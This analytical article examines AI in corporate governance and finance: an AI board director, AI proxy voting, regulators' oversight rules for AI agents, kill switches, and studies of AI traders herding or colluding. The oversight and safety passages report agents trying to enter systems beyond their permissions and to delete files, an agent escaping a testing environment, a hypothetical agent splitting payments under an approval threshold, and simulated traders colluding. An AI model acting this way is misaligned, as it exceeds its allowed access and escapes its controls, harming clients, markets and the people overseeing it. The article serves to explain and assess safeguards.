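Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, named an AI system called SKAI a voting director in October 2025. On a board of nine, a single vote would change a majority decision only if the other eight directors were split four to four. SKAI could have more influence through its analysis, because directors who were unsure might wait for it before forming their own views.

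Who controls such a system may matter more than the system itself. Someone has to choose SKAI's model, write its instructions and decide which documents it receives. If the fund's managers do this, they could influence the vote of a board member that is supposed to oversee them. To judge whether SKAI has real authority, an outsider would need to know how often its vote decided the result, whether anyone can change its instructions between meetings and what happens when its vote conflicts with the position of the government that owns the fund.

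### AI and shareholder votes

Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as executives' pay and large mergers. Fund managers cast many of these votes on behalf of savers. The laws that keep AI off boards do not stop fund managers from using it to decide how to vote, so AI could influence board elections more easily than it could join a board.

Most fund managers have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that research the questions on the ballot, recommend how to vote and often handle the voting. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have an estimated 90% of the market, according to Mondaq's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors*.

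In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages over $7 trillion, said it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies and replace them with Proxy IQ, an internal AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The bank had already removed the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* (2026), so the new step was to stop using them to manage the votes. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the bank would complete the change by the end of March.

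Accounts differ on how much of its proxy voting JPMorgan has delegated to AI. *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) says that JPMorgan would rely solely on the AI platform. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers, and *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (The Daily Upside, 2026) says the managers use its data to guide their votes. The managers still formally make the decisions, but how much they decide in practice depends on how often they depart from the recommendations.

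Fund managers have little financial reason to spend time deciding how to vote their funds' shares. Suppose a fund owns 2% of a company, and careful research leads to a better vote that makes the company worth £10 million more (invented figures). The fund's savers gain £200,000. If the fund charges 0.5% a year, its manager earns an extra £1,000 a year, and only if the fund's vote changed the result. The other 98% of the gain goes to shareholders who did none of the work. A manager can therefore accept an AI recommendation on most votes and lose almost nothing, which makes voting one of the easiest financial decisions for people to give up.

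People had handed over much of this work before AI arrived. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), a director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says that fund managers came to believe they had to vote on everything, and that outsourcing was the cheapest way to do it. Daly complains that proxy advisers gained influence over companies without buying shares, and admits that the SEC's past guidance contributed. JPMorgan's switch arguably returns some control to the people responsible for savers' money, since its staff can change how Proxy IQ works.

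Using an internal tool also brings back a conflict of interest. Earlier SEC guidance, since withdrawn, indicated that fund managers could deal with their own conflicts by leaving votes to an outside adviser. JPMorgan earns fees from lending to companies and arranging their mergers, and its asset managers vote on the pay of the executives who choose their companies' banks. If an internal tool slightly favored the bank's clients, the bias would be hard to detect from any single vote. A better test would be to compare the tool's recommendations for clients with those for similar companies that are not clients.

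Proxy advisers have less power over shareholder votes than Daly's criticism might suggest. ISS supported 15% of environmental proposals in 2025, down from 61%, according to figures from the consultancy Georgeson reported by The Daily Upside. Average shareholder support for these proposals fell only from 21% to 15%. The proposals may have changed, but if most investors had followed ISS, support would have started much higher and fallen much further.

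Other fund managers may copy JPMorgan. Wells Fargo introduced its own voting platform a few weeks later, using technology from Broadridge Financial Solutions, according to Directors' Institute's *Data-Driven Governance* (2026). Votes could become more varied than they were under two dominant advisers if each manager builds a tool around its own views, but if most managers buy similar tools from a few suppliers, those suppliers could gain the same kind of influence. The carmaker's directors might then be elected because of recommendations that no shareholder had examined.

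## Rules that keep a named person responsible inside firms

A bank's directors are responsible for everything the bank does, but they will never see most of what its AI agents do. Regulators therefore want firms to put specific people in charge of each AI system and limit what it can do without them. Much of their advice on how to do this is voluntary. The binding rules mostly determine who is responsible when something goes wrong, and few require a person to approve an agent's actions.

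### Safeguards for an agent that moves client money

Suppose a wealth manager has an AI agent that makes 1,000 payments a day for its clients, such as withdrawals, tax bills and transfers between a client's own accounts. Most of the payments are small, but the larger ones account for most of the money. All figures for this firm are invented.

| Size of payment | Payments a day | Total value |
|---|---|---|
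| Under £10,000 | 900 | £1.8 million |
| £10,000 to £100,000 | 90 | £2.7 million |
| Over £100,000 | 10 | £2.5 million |

The most cautious arrangement is human in the loop, in which an employee approves every payment. In its June draft guidance, the FSB suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. For a firm making 1,000 payments a day, checks of three minutes each would take 50 hours, or about seven full-time employees. One employee checking them all would have about 25 seconds for each payment.

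The firm could instead require approval only above a certain value, which the draft recommends for agents that handle customers' funds. A threshold of £10,000 would cut the work to five hours a day and still cover 74% of the money. But an agent told to pay a £95,000 bill by noon might split it into ten payments of £9,500 because they go through faster, without intending to deceive anyone. To prevent this, the firm would have to apply the threshold to the total each recipient receives over a day or a week.

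With a human on the loop, the agent makes payments by itself and an employee steps in when necessary, for example when the agent reports low confidence. However, the employee may not notice a problem quickly. If a fraudster tricked the agent into sending ten payments of £9,000 a minute, and the employee noticed after 20 minutes, the firm would lose £1.8 million. A cap of £300,000 an hour on payments without approval would limit the loss to that amount and still leave room for ordinary small payments, which average £225,000 an hour over an eight-hour day.

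The FSB calls the person who sets that cap a "human in command". This person decides how much autonomy the agent has and what limits it works within, but does not have to approve or watch individual payments. The FSB intends this oversight for highly autonomous systems. The person has real control only if the agent cannot get around the limits.

Firms can make that harder by restricting an agent's permissions. The draft recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires, and keeping agents out of payment systems so that a person has to execute the transfer. Recent tests show why instructions alone are not enough. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers could manipulate a large life insurer's agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. In July, an OpenAI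 agent escaped from a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, CNA reports.

An audit trail records what the agent did, though it cannot recover money already paid out. The draft suggests logging the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, the outcome and whether the agent classified the task as a success. The record of tools is probably the most useful part, because it does not depend on the agent's explanation of its actions. For example, if an agent needed only one client's bank details but opened 500 client files, the firm would have reason to investigate even if every payment was correct.

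The FSB also proposes that firms look for reviewers who approve everything without changes, which may be a sign of rubber-stamping. This check is more informative when the agent makes more errors. At the £10,000 threshold, a reviewer would see 2,000 payments in a month of 20 working days. If one payment in 200 were wrong, a reviewer who caught half the errors would have less than a 1% chance of going a month without rejecting anything, so such a record would be very suspicious. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, the same reviewer would reject nothing in about 90% of months. A firm with a very accurate agent would therefore learn little from approval rates and would need to plant errors to test its reviewers. The draft also recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and assigning the monitoring to staff who did not design the agent.

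As firms add agents, other AI systems will do some of the monitoring. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes how a monitoring system could alert a person when an agent drifts outside its limits. It adds that some securities regulators are experimenting with this idea, which they call "AI as a judge". The person's workload would still grow with the number of agents. If each agent made 1,000 payments a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, one agent would produce ten false alarms a day, and 100 agents would produce 1,000. If each alarm and each approval took three minutes, checking those 1,000 alarms would take as long as approving every payment made by a single agent.

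The last resort is a kill switch, which the FSB says can shut the agent down completely or hand its work back to people in stages. A staged handover matters for client money because a sudden stop could come after the agent had sold a client's shares but before it had paid the deposit on the client's house. Someone at the firm has to know how to finish the agent's work by hand.

### What the FSB changed in October

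The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It has 12 practices, four on how a firm governs AI in general and eight on managing each system from first risk assessment to retirement, including human oversight, which is the tenth practice. The FSB strengthened the passages on AI agents after comments on the draft. According to CNA, in the final version the FSB describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

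The draft had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, so this is mostly a change of emphasis, but it is useful because a payment's value is a poor measure of its risk. A £200,000 transfer to an account the client has used for ten years is fairly safe. A £4,000 payment to an account added yesterday, after an email asking to change the client's bank details, looks like a common fraud. Under a £10,000 threshold, the reviewer would check the first payment but not the second. The wealth manager could add triggers for new recipients and recent changes of details. If these caught another 40 payments a day, reviewing them would take two more hours. Ordinary software should apply the triggers, because an agent that has misunderstood a payment may also misjudge its risk.

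The FSB also dropped a line from the draft that advised firms to adapt their staff procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB instead says firms should recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds that agents' abilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

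This was a sensible change. An employee who has handled payments honestly for five years will probably do so next week, and has a job and a reputation to lose. An agent has no job or reputation at stake, and a supplier can replace the model behind it overnight, so its record may in effect belong to a different system. Comparing agents to employees is still partly useful, since the draft recommends giving each agent its own identifier, as a firm does with staff, so that the firm can tell which agent did what.

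None of the 12 practices is binding. The law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors anyway, because they bring together what major regulators already ask for (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The trade association GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other capital-market firms, welcomed the consultation on the draft and the FSB's leadership. There is a good case for leaving the details to firms, because a threshold that suits a wealth manager would be impractical for a bank that moves billions, but it also lets firms choose a convenient threshold. The wealth manager could set its threshold at £100,000, review ten payments a day and leave 64% of the money unchecked, while still claiming to follow the guidance.

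### The UK's named managers

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes each senior manager responsible for areas of the firm set out in a written statement. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers to account, and it took effect for banks in 2016. If the firm breaks a rule in one of a manager's areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they can show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

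At the wealth manager, the chief operating officer might be responsible for payments. If the agent sent £1.8 million to a fraudster, that alone would not make the officer liable. The regulator would ask whether the officer understood what the agent could do, had it tested, set a cap and acted on earlier warnings. The regime therefore doesn't require anyone to approve payments, though a manager would find it hard to defend letting an untested agent run without limits.

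Regulators have already used the regime against a manager over a technology supplier. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and the failures that followed locked many customers out. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier properly. The bank paid £48.65 million in fines.

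Mills concluded in July that the regime remains sound. None of the firms that took part in the review argued for changing it, although many were working out how to comply as they automate more. This is fairly weak evidence that the regime will keep working, since established firms have already paid to comply with it and have little reason to ask for stricter rules. Mills also expects the regime to come under strain once AI prepares or carries out actions and people only approve or observe them. Some of the UK's rules would have to change if AI became fully autonomous.

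These rules are harder to apply when several parties are involved. Suppose a firm's chief operating officer approves an AI agent in March after thorough tests. In April, the supplier updates the model. In May, a client's own AI agent sends an ambiguous instruction, and the firm's agent pays the wrong person. The officer took reasonable steps with the system that existed in March, the supplier never dealt with the client, and the client did not write the instruction. Whether anyone is personally responsible may depend on whether the officer should have retested the agent in April, but the firm might not have known about the update.

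In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology companies. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks that autonomy creates and how to control them, both in real time and under stress, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. Firms should also work out how to tell when a customer is using an agent, what that agent has permission to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. A firm or manager that breaks existing rules could face a fine, a ban or prosecution, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

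Examples the FCA published in October suggest that some firms have much simpler problems. Some had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise concerns or challenge a decision. Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) adds that others had no formal process for testing and approving AI, which left gaps in their records. A named manager at such a firm would struggle to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, so managers have a strong personal reason to insist on a formal process before the firm deploys AI.

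### Whether existing rules are enough

UK authorities have so far relied on rules written before AI agents existed. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The Bank of England replied in April with a letter describing its work programme on AI.

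In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a central banking conference that relying on a person to approve every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, 2026). She said the existing frameworks were written without autonomous agents in mind and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) had reported similar doubts among executives at the Bank and the FSB, who thought it more important to keep someone accountable overall.

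Breeden and Mills both expect the present rules to come under pressure as agents gain autonomy, and neither proposes requiring a person to approve every payment. Breeden is more open to new frameworks and is concerned with the stability of the whole system, where many agents could react to the same event at once. No senior manager at a single firm could prevent that. Mills reviewed services for ordinary customers, where the firm a customer dealt with can usually be identified.

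Other officials see less need for change. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI for now, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation" but said delegation has always carried the risk that an agent's aims differ from its employer's. He wanted good governance and compliance with current rules rather than new ones.

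Comparing AI systems to human agents is helpful but limited, because firms manage the risk with human agents partly through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, none of which works on software. Firms would have to replace those incentives with limits and tests, and a rule that only holds the manager responsible does not specify which ones.

The authorities probably still have some time. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The respondents may not be typical of the sector, and firms judged their own agents' autonomy. Even so, the results suggest that the hardest cases for the Senior Managers Regime have yet to arise.

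The committee's complaint is weaker than it was in January, because the FCA has since published both its examples and its expectations. But each firm must still decide how much testing and understanding is enough, and managers may not find out whether they chose correctly until a regulator investigates a failure. The FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If it published what it learned from these reports, managers would have a much clearer idea of which precautions work, without having to wait for enforcement cases.

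### What other laws require

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on human oversight, but it covers very little of finance. The Act treats two financial uses as high-risk: assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A lender that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not require anyone to approve each loan or apply to trading systems or the wealth manager's payment agent.

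The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so lenders have little experience complying with them.

EU data-protection law covers more firms, but only decisions about individuals. It restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. These rules would rarely cover a payment a client requested, but they might cover an agent's decision to freeze the client's account.

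SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the EU's highest court that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023, the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a bank cannot avoid the rule by having an employee act on the score without much thought. The UK loosened its version of the rule in 2025 to allow more automated decisions, but it still counts a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved.

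In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on how banks should manage models, but excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. The blog essay *Agent Risk Management* takes the exclusion as a sign that the old methods for checking models do not fit agents, rather than as permission to ignore them. Older rules still apply to particular activities. For example, the chief executive of a US broker with direct access to an exchange must certify every year that its trading controls comply with the rules, whatever software sends the orders.

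Singapore's approach is closer to the UK's. In its guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, asks firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their main functions. In November 2025, it proposed further guidelines that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI, with more human oversight where the risks are greater. In a voluntary framework for AI agents published in January 2026, the government asks organisations to set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible one.

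| Rule or guidance | Must a person approve the decision? | Must a person be able to step in? | Who is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB guidance (voluntary) | Only when an action meets the firm's triggers | Yes | The firm and its staff, under local law |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | No | Only if that is a reasonable step | A named manager, and the firm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | Yes | The developer and the firm that uses the system |
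| EU data-protection law | Only where no exception applies | Usually, if the customer asks | The firm |
| US model guidance, April 2026 | Does not cover agents | Does not cover agents | The firm, under older rules |
| Singapore guidance (partly proposed) | At checkpoints that the firm sets | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Senior managers, and the firm |

### Whether liability without control protects anyone

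A client who loses money to a fraudster mainly wants it back, and it matters little to them whether anyone controlled the AI agent. Requiring the firm to repay its clients protects them even if no employee could have prevented the loss, as long as the firm has enough money to pay. Four UK regulators, including the FCA, confirmed in October that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

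Making managers personally liable is meant to change what they do before anything goes wrong, but the incentive may be weaker than it looks. Suppose the chief operating officer would earn an extra £50,000 by launching the payment agent three months early, without a full set of tests (invented figures again). Launching early carries a 5% chance of a serious failure, and the regulator would punish the officer after 30% of such failures. If the penalty were £80,000, about the size of the TSB fine, the expected cost to the officer would be only £1,200. Even a ban that cost them £2 million in future earnings would have an expected cost of £30,000, still less than the bonus. Many managers would refuse to launch early anyway, out of conscience or fear of disgrace, but regulators probably should not rely on punishment alone.

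Liability can still help if the manager controls the most important decisions. The chief operating officer cannot judge 1,000 payments a day, but can delay the launch, lower the cap or refuse the agent access to the payment system. Holding the officer responsible for those decisions is fair and protects clients without requiring anyone to read each payment. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. The term fits an employee with 25 seconds to approve each payment much better than it fits the officer.

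A manager has much less control over a system that someone else built. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. For those systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Greenberg Traurig reports that the FCA found that some firms accepted such assurances without testing them, and that one firm had to redesign a product when its supplier retired the underlying model. If most firms rely on their suppliers this way, a manager who does the same may be able to argue that it was a reasonable step. The threat of liability would then do little to improve controls.

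The manager could recover some control by negotiating for advance notice of updates and the right to test each one, and by keeping a second supplier or a manual process to fall back on. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get those terms from a large AI company. It could still keep the cap and the approval triggers in its own software, where an update to the supplier's model would not affect them.

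Regulators could also check whether a named manager has the power that the firm's documents give them. A supervisor might visit on an ordinary day, ask the chief operating officer to stop the payment agent, and count how many payments go out before it stops. If the officer had to phone the supplier first, the regulator would learn that the officer can't stop the agent alone before a client lost any money.

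## Limits on speed and autonomy across the market

A fund can test its AI, cap its losses and keep a capable person in charge, and still lose money in a crash that other firms' systems cause. These precautions also do little to prevent the crash. In an invented example, ten equally large funds use AI systems that sell as prices fall. For every 1% fall, they together sell enough to push the price down another 0.5%. That extra fall triggers more selling, which lowers the price another 0.25%, and so on. An initial fall of x grows to x/(1 − m), where m is the further fall that each 1% sets off, here 0.5, so bad news that would have lowered the price by 2% lowers it by 4%.

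If one fund switches off its automatic selling, m drops to 0.45 and the price still falls 3.6%. If all ten halve their selling, it falls 2.7%. A fund that holds its shares while its rivals sell bears the whole cost of doing so, but all ten share the benefit, so each has a reason to let the others hold back instead.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee thinks agents still play a limited part in the most important financial functions. In the October survey by the Bank and the FCA, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank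 Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Retail investors may be moving faster. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* reports that, according to the US broker Robinhood, over 150,000 of its customers have opened accounts since May for AI agents to trade in.

### Failures faster than people could react

Two well-documented failures of conventional programs unfolded within minutes. The first began at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when a US mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures, described what followed in a joint report that September. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among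 themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

The contract lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

A second crisis followed in shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply, which was prudent for each firm but left few buyers. Some orders met only placeholder offers, which market makers post when they do not want to trade, at prices as low as a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The fund company's program was probably not the only cause, since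 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same futures market.

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, suffered heavy losses from an error in its own systems. According to the SEC's 2013 order against it, staff installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server ran an old function that kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

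Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm did not treat such emails as alerts. Staff trying to fix the problem then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of positions, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in roughly a second.

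### The stops that already exist

US and European rules now require several kinds of automatic limit. The thresholds in the table for pauses and halts apply to US shares.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order breaches a limit on price, size or total exposure | The firm's or broker's system blocks the order |
| Firm kill switch | A person or an automatic trigger at the firm | The system cancels the firm's open orders |
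| Price band for one share | The price stays at the edge of its band, usually 5% for large companies, for 15 seconds | Exchanges pause trading in that share for at least 5 minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, from the previous day's close | Exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Exchanges close for the day |

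A pre-trade limit is the best protection against an error like Knight's because it acts before the firm owns anything. But the rule requiring such limits was already in force at the time, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. A kill switch, used after trading has begun, can cancel orders still waiting at the exchange, but the firm has to sell or keep whatever it has already bought.

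Circuit breakers give people time to find out why prices are falling, and they apply to every firm at once. They halt trading whether a faulty program or bad news caused the fall. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall in the market triggered a halt in US share trading on four days, and most of the selling was a response to real events.

Halts can also trap investors. A fund that has to repay a lender by 3 p.m. but can't sell its halted shares may sell bonds or foreign shares instead, which spreads the fall to those markets. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 US shares and exchange-traded products on 24 August 2015. Many of those products held baskets of shares, and traders could not value a basket reliably while some of its shares were not trading.

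Investors who fear being locked in by a trading halt sell before the market reaches the limit, which can bring the halt on sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. On the system's fourth day, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the system that evening. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. A wider gap, as in the US, weakens this incentive but does not remove it.

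### A market-wide stop for AI agents

In the June speech where she doubted that people could approve every agent action, Breeden also asked whether authorities need a way to restrict or halt trading across a whole market when malfunctioning AI sets off a crash. She presented this as a research question, not a plan. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

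Suppose an AI supplier's update makes its model misread company debts, and agents at 60 firms start selling the same shares. A circuit breaker would act only after the price had fallen far enough, and it would stop everyone from trading. A stop aimed at the faulty model could halt those agents in shares, bonds and currencies at once, while people and other programs carried on trading. At present, however, an exchange would not know which of its orders came from that model.

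The main danger of stopping the agents is a repeat of the second half of the 2010 crash. If they also supplied 40% of the offers to buy, those offers would disappear along with the selling. Letting the agents reduce their holdings but not add to them would, in a falling market, allow sales and block purchases. Slowing all their orders might be safer than stopping them, though some damage would continue. Each firm would also need people who could take over its positions at short notice.

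A stop also requires a point where orders can be blocked. Exchanges provide one for shares and futures, because nearly all the relevant orders pass through them. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warns that AI may bring fast, automated trading to markets where investors deal directly with one another, and where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. If two banks' agents negotiated a bond price between themselves, as in the Microsoft trade, the authority would need access to the banks' own systems to stop them. It would also need help from authorities abroad, because a halt in London would not stop the same agents trading in New York.

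Exchanges have even less control over bank deposits. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that even legitimate AI agents could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards by moving customers' money quickly. A delay on large withdrawals would slow a run, but customers who expected the delay might pull out sooner, as China's investors did.

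The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to find out which features of agents make them trade alike. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is a simulated market in which LLM-based portfolio managers and managers following fixed rules face the same conditions. The researchers vary these conditions and record how the LLMs interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints. They also plan to study stress and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

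The project was still under way in November. It might be most useful for finding quirks that agents share, such as the tendency of DX's agents to pick the last asset on the visible list, which no firm would notice by watching only its own agent. But a simulation includes only the shocks that researchers think of, and a simulated manager cannot lose real clients. Setting the trigger for a real market-wide stop on this evidence alone would be risky.

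### Whether AI traders run, herd or collude

Experiments on how AI traders behave in groups have produced apparently contradictory results. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank bulletin, describes an experiment that put AI investors into a simulated mutual fund. Each had to choose between withdrawing early for a small, certain payment and staying for a larger, uncertain one. Withdrawals hurt those who stay, so an investor who expects others to leave has a reason to leave too.

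The researchers varied the strength of the economy. When it was strong enough, the fund could survive even if everyone withdrew, so nobody had a good reason to. When it was weak enough, the fund would fail whatever the investors did. In between, each investor's best choice was to do what the others did.

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after every result. When the fund's investment could default, they all withdrew, even in a strong economy. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

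For example, suppose withdrawing always pays £1.00, while staying pays £1.20 nine times in ten and nothing in the tenth case, a default. Staying is better because it pays £1.08 on average. Suppose also that the algorithm has learned this average as its score for staying, and that each new payoff moves the score a fifth of the way towards that payoff. A single default lowers the score to £0.86. The algorithm then withdraws and rarely tries staying again, so it seldom gets the results that would correct the score.

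The LLM investors never withdrew in a strong economy, and the risk of default did not change their behaviour. In the middle range of economic strength, identical LLMs with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed. Their choices became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy's strength. *Ex Machina*, the full paper, notes that this fits the standard theory, in which each investor withdraws if its estimate falls below a certain level.

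In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with LLMs in place of people. The LLMs relied mostly on their private information, followed market trends less than people did and made more rational decisions. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But in situations where following others was the rational choice, the LLMs could be led to herd by instructions that explicitly guided them towards maximising profit, as a fund's instructions to its agent very likely would.

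The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Hansen and Lee tested whether an investor ignores its own information to copy others, while Anand and colleagues tested whether investors abandon a fund together. Anand and colleagues' most alarming result also came from algorithms that learn by trial and error, which Hansen and Lee did not test. The LLMs in both studies mostly behaved sensibly.

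Neither result rules out the herding that most worries the Bank, in which agents sell together because they run similar models on the same news. This can happen without any agent copying another. If N agents each trade an amount that typically varies by s, and any two agents' trades have a correlation of r, their average trade typically varies by s × √(r + (1 − r)/N). With 1,000 independent agents, that is about 3% of s, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 55% of s, and adding another million agents would barely reduce it.

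Nobody knows the real correlation, though there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, three companies accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with suppliers of AI models, according to Lewis Silkin. Klement, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, describes an experiment in which Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 descriptions of a share with different prices, forecasts and trends. The more capable models' valuations varied less from one description to the next than one might hope. Klement infers that wider use of AI would make investors act more alike. But the test mainly measured how far each model stuck to its own view, which is only indirect evidence about whether different firms would sell on the same day.

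Collusion is a separate risk, because it can make trading calm and profitable for the agents while other investors lose. Suppose two traders know a share is worth 10p more than its price, and every 10,000 shares they buy raises the price they pay by 1p. If they compete, each buys about 33,000 shares and makes £1,111. If each buys only 25,000, each makes £1,250. The price then rises by 5p instead of 6.7p, so whoever sells to them gets less and the price reflects less of what the traders know. Either trader could cheat by buying 37,500 shares and make £1,406, so such arrangements normally need an agreement.

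Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated Q-learning traders could learn to limit their trading without communicating. In quiet markets, they learned to respond to an unusually large price move by trading heavily for a while, which made it unprofitable for any one trader to break the pattern. In noisier markets, they held back because of something closer to the hot stove effect. Heavy trading sometimes lost money by chance, so the algorithms lowered their estimate of its value and stopped trying it. The same flaw in learning can therefore produce extra profits in one market and a ruinous run in another, depending on which action the algorithms learn to avoid.

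These are simple algorithms in small simulated markets, and a real firm would probably notice if its system gave up a profitable strategy after a few losses. Still, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Circuit breakers would not help against collusion because it does not cause a crash. Since the agents can collude without an agreement, investigators would have to look instead for prices that respond too little to news.

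### Auctions that remove the prize for speed

Stops limit the damage after something has gone wrong, but firms still have a reason to drop human review, because the fastest order wins. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed removing this advantage of speed through frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them together at one price.

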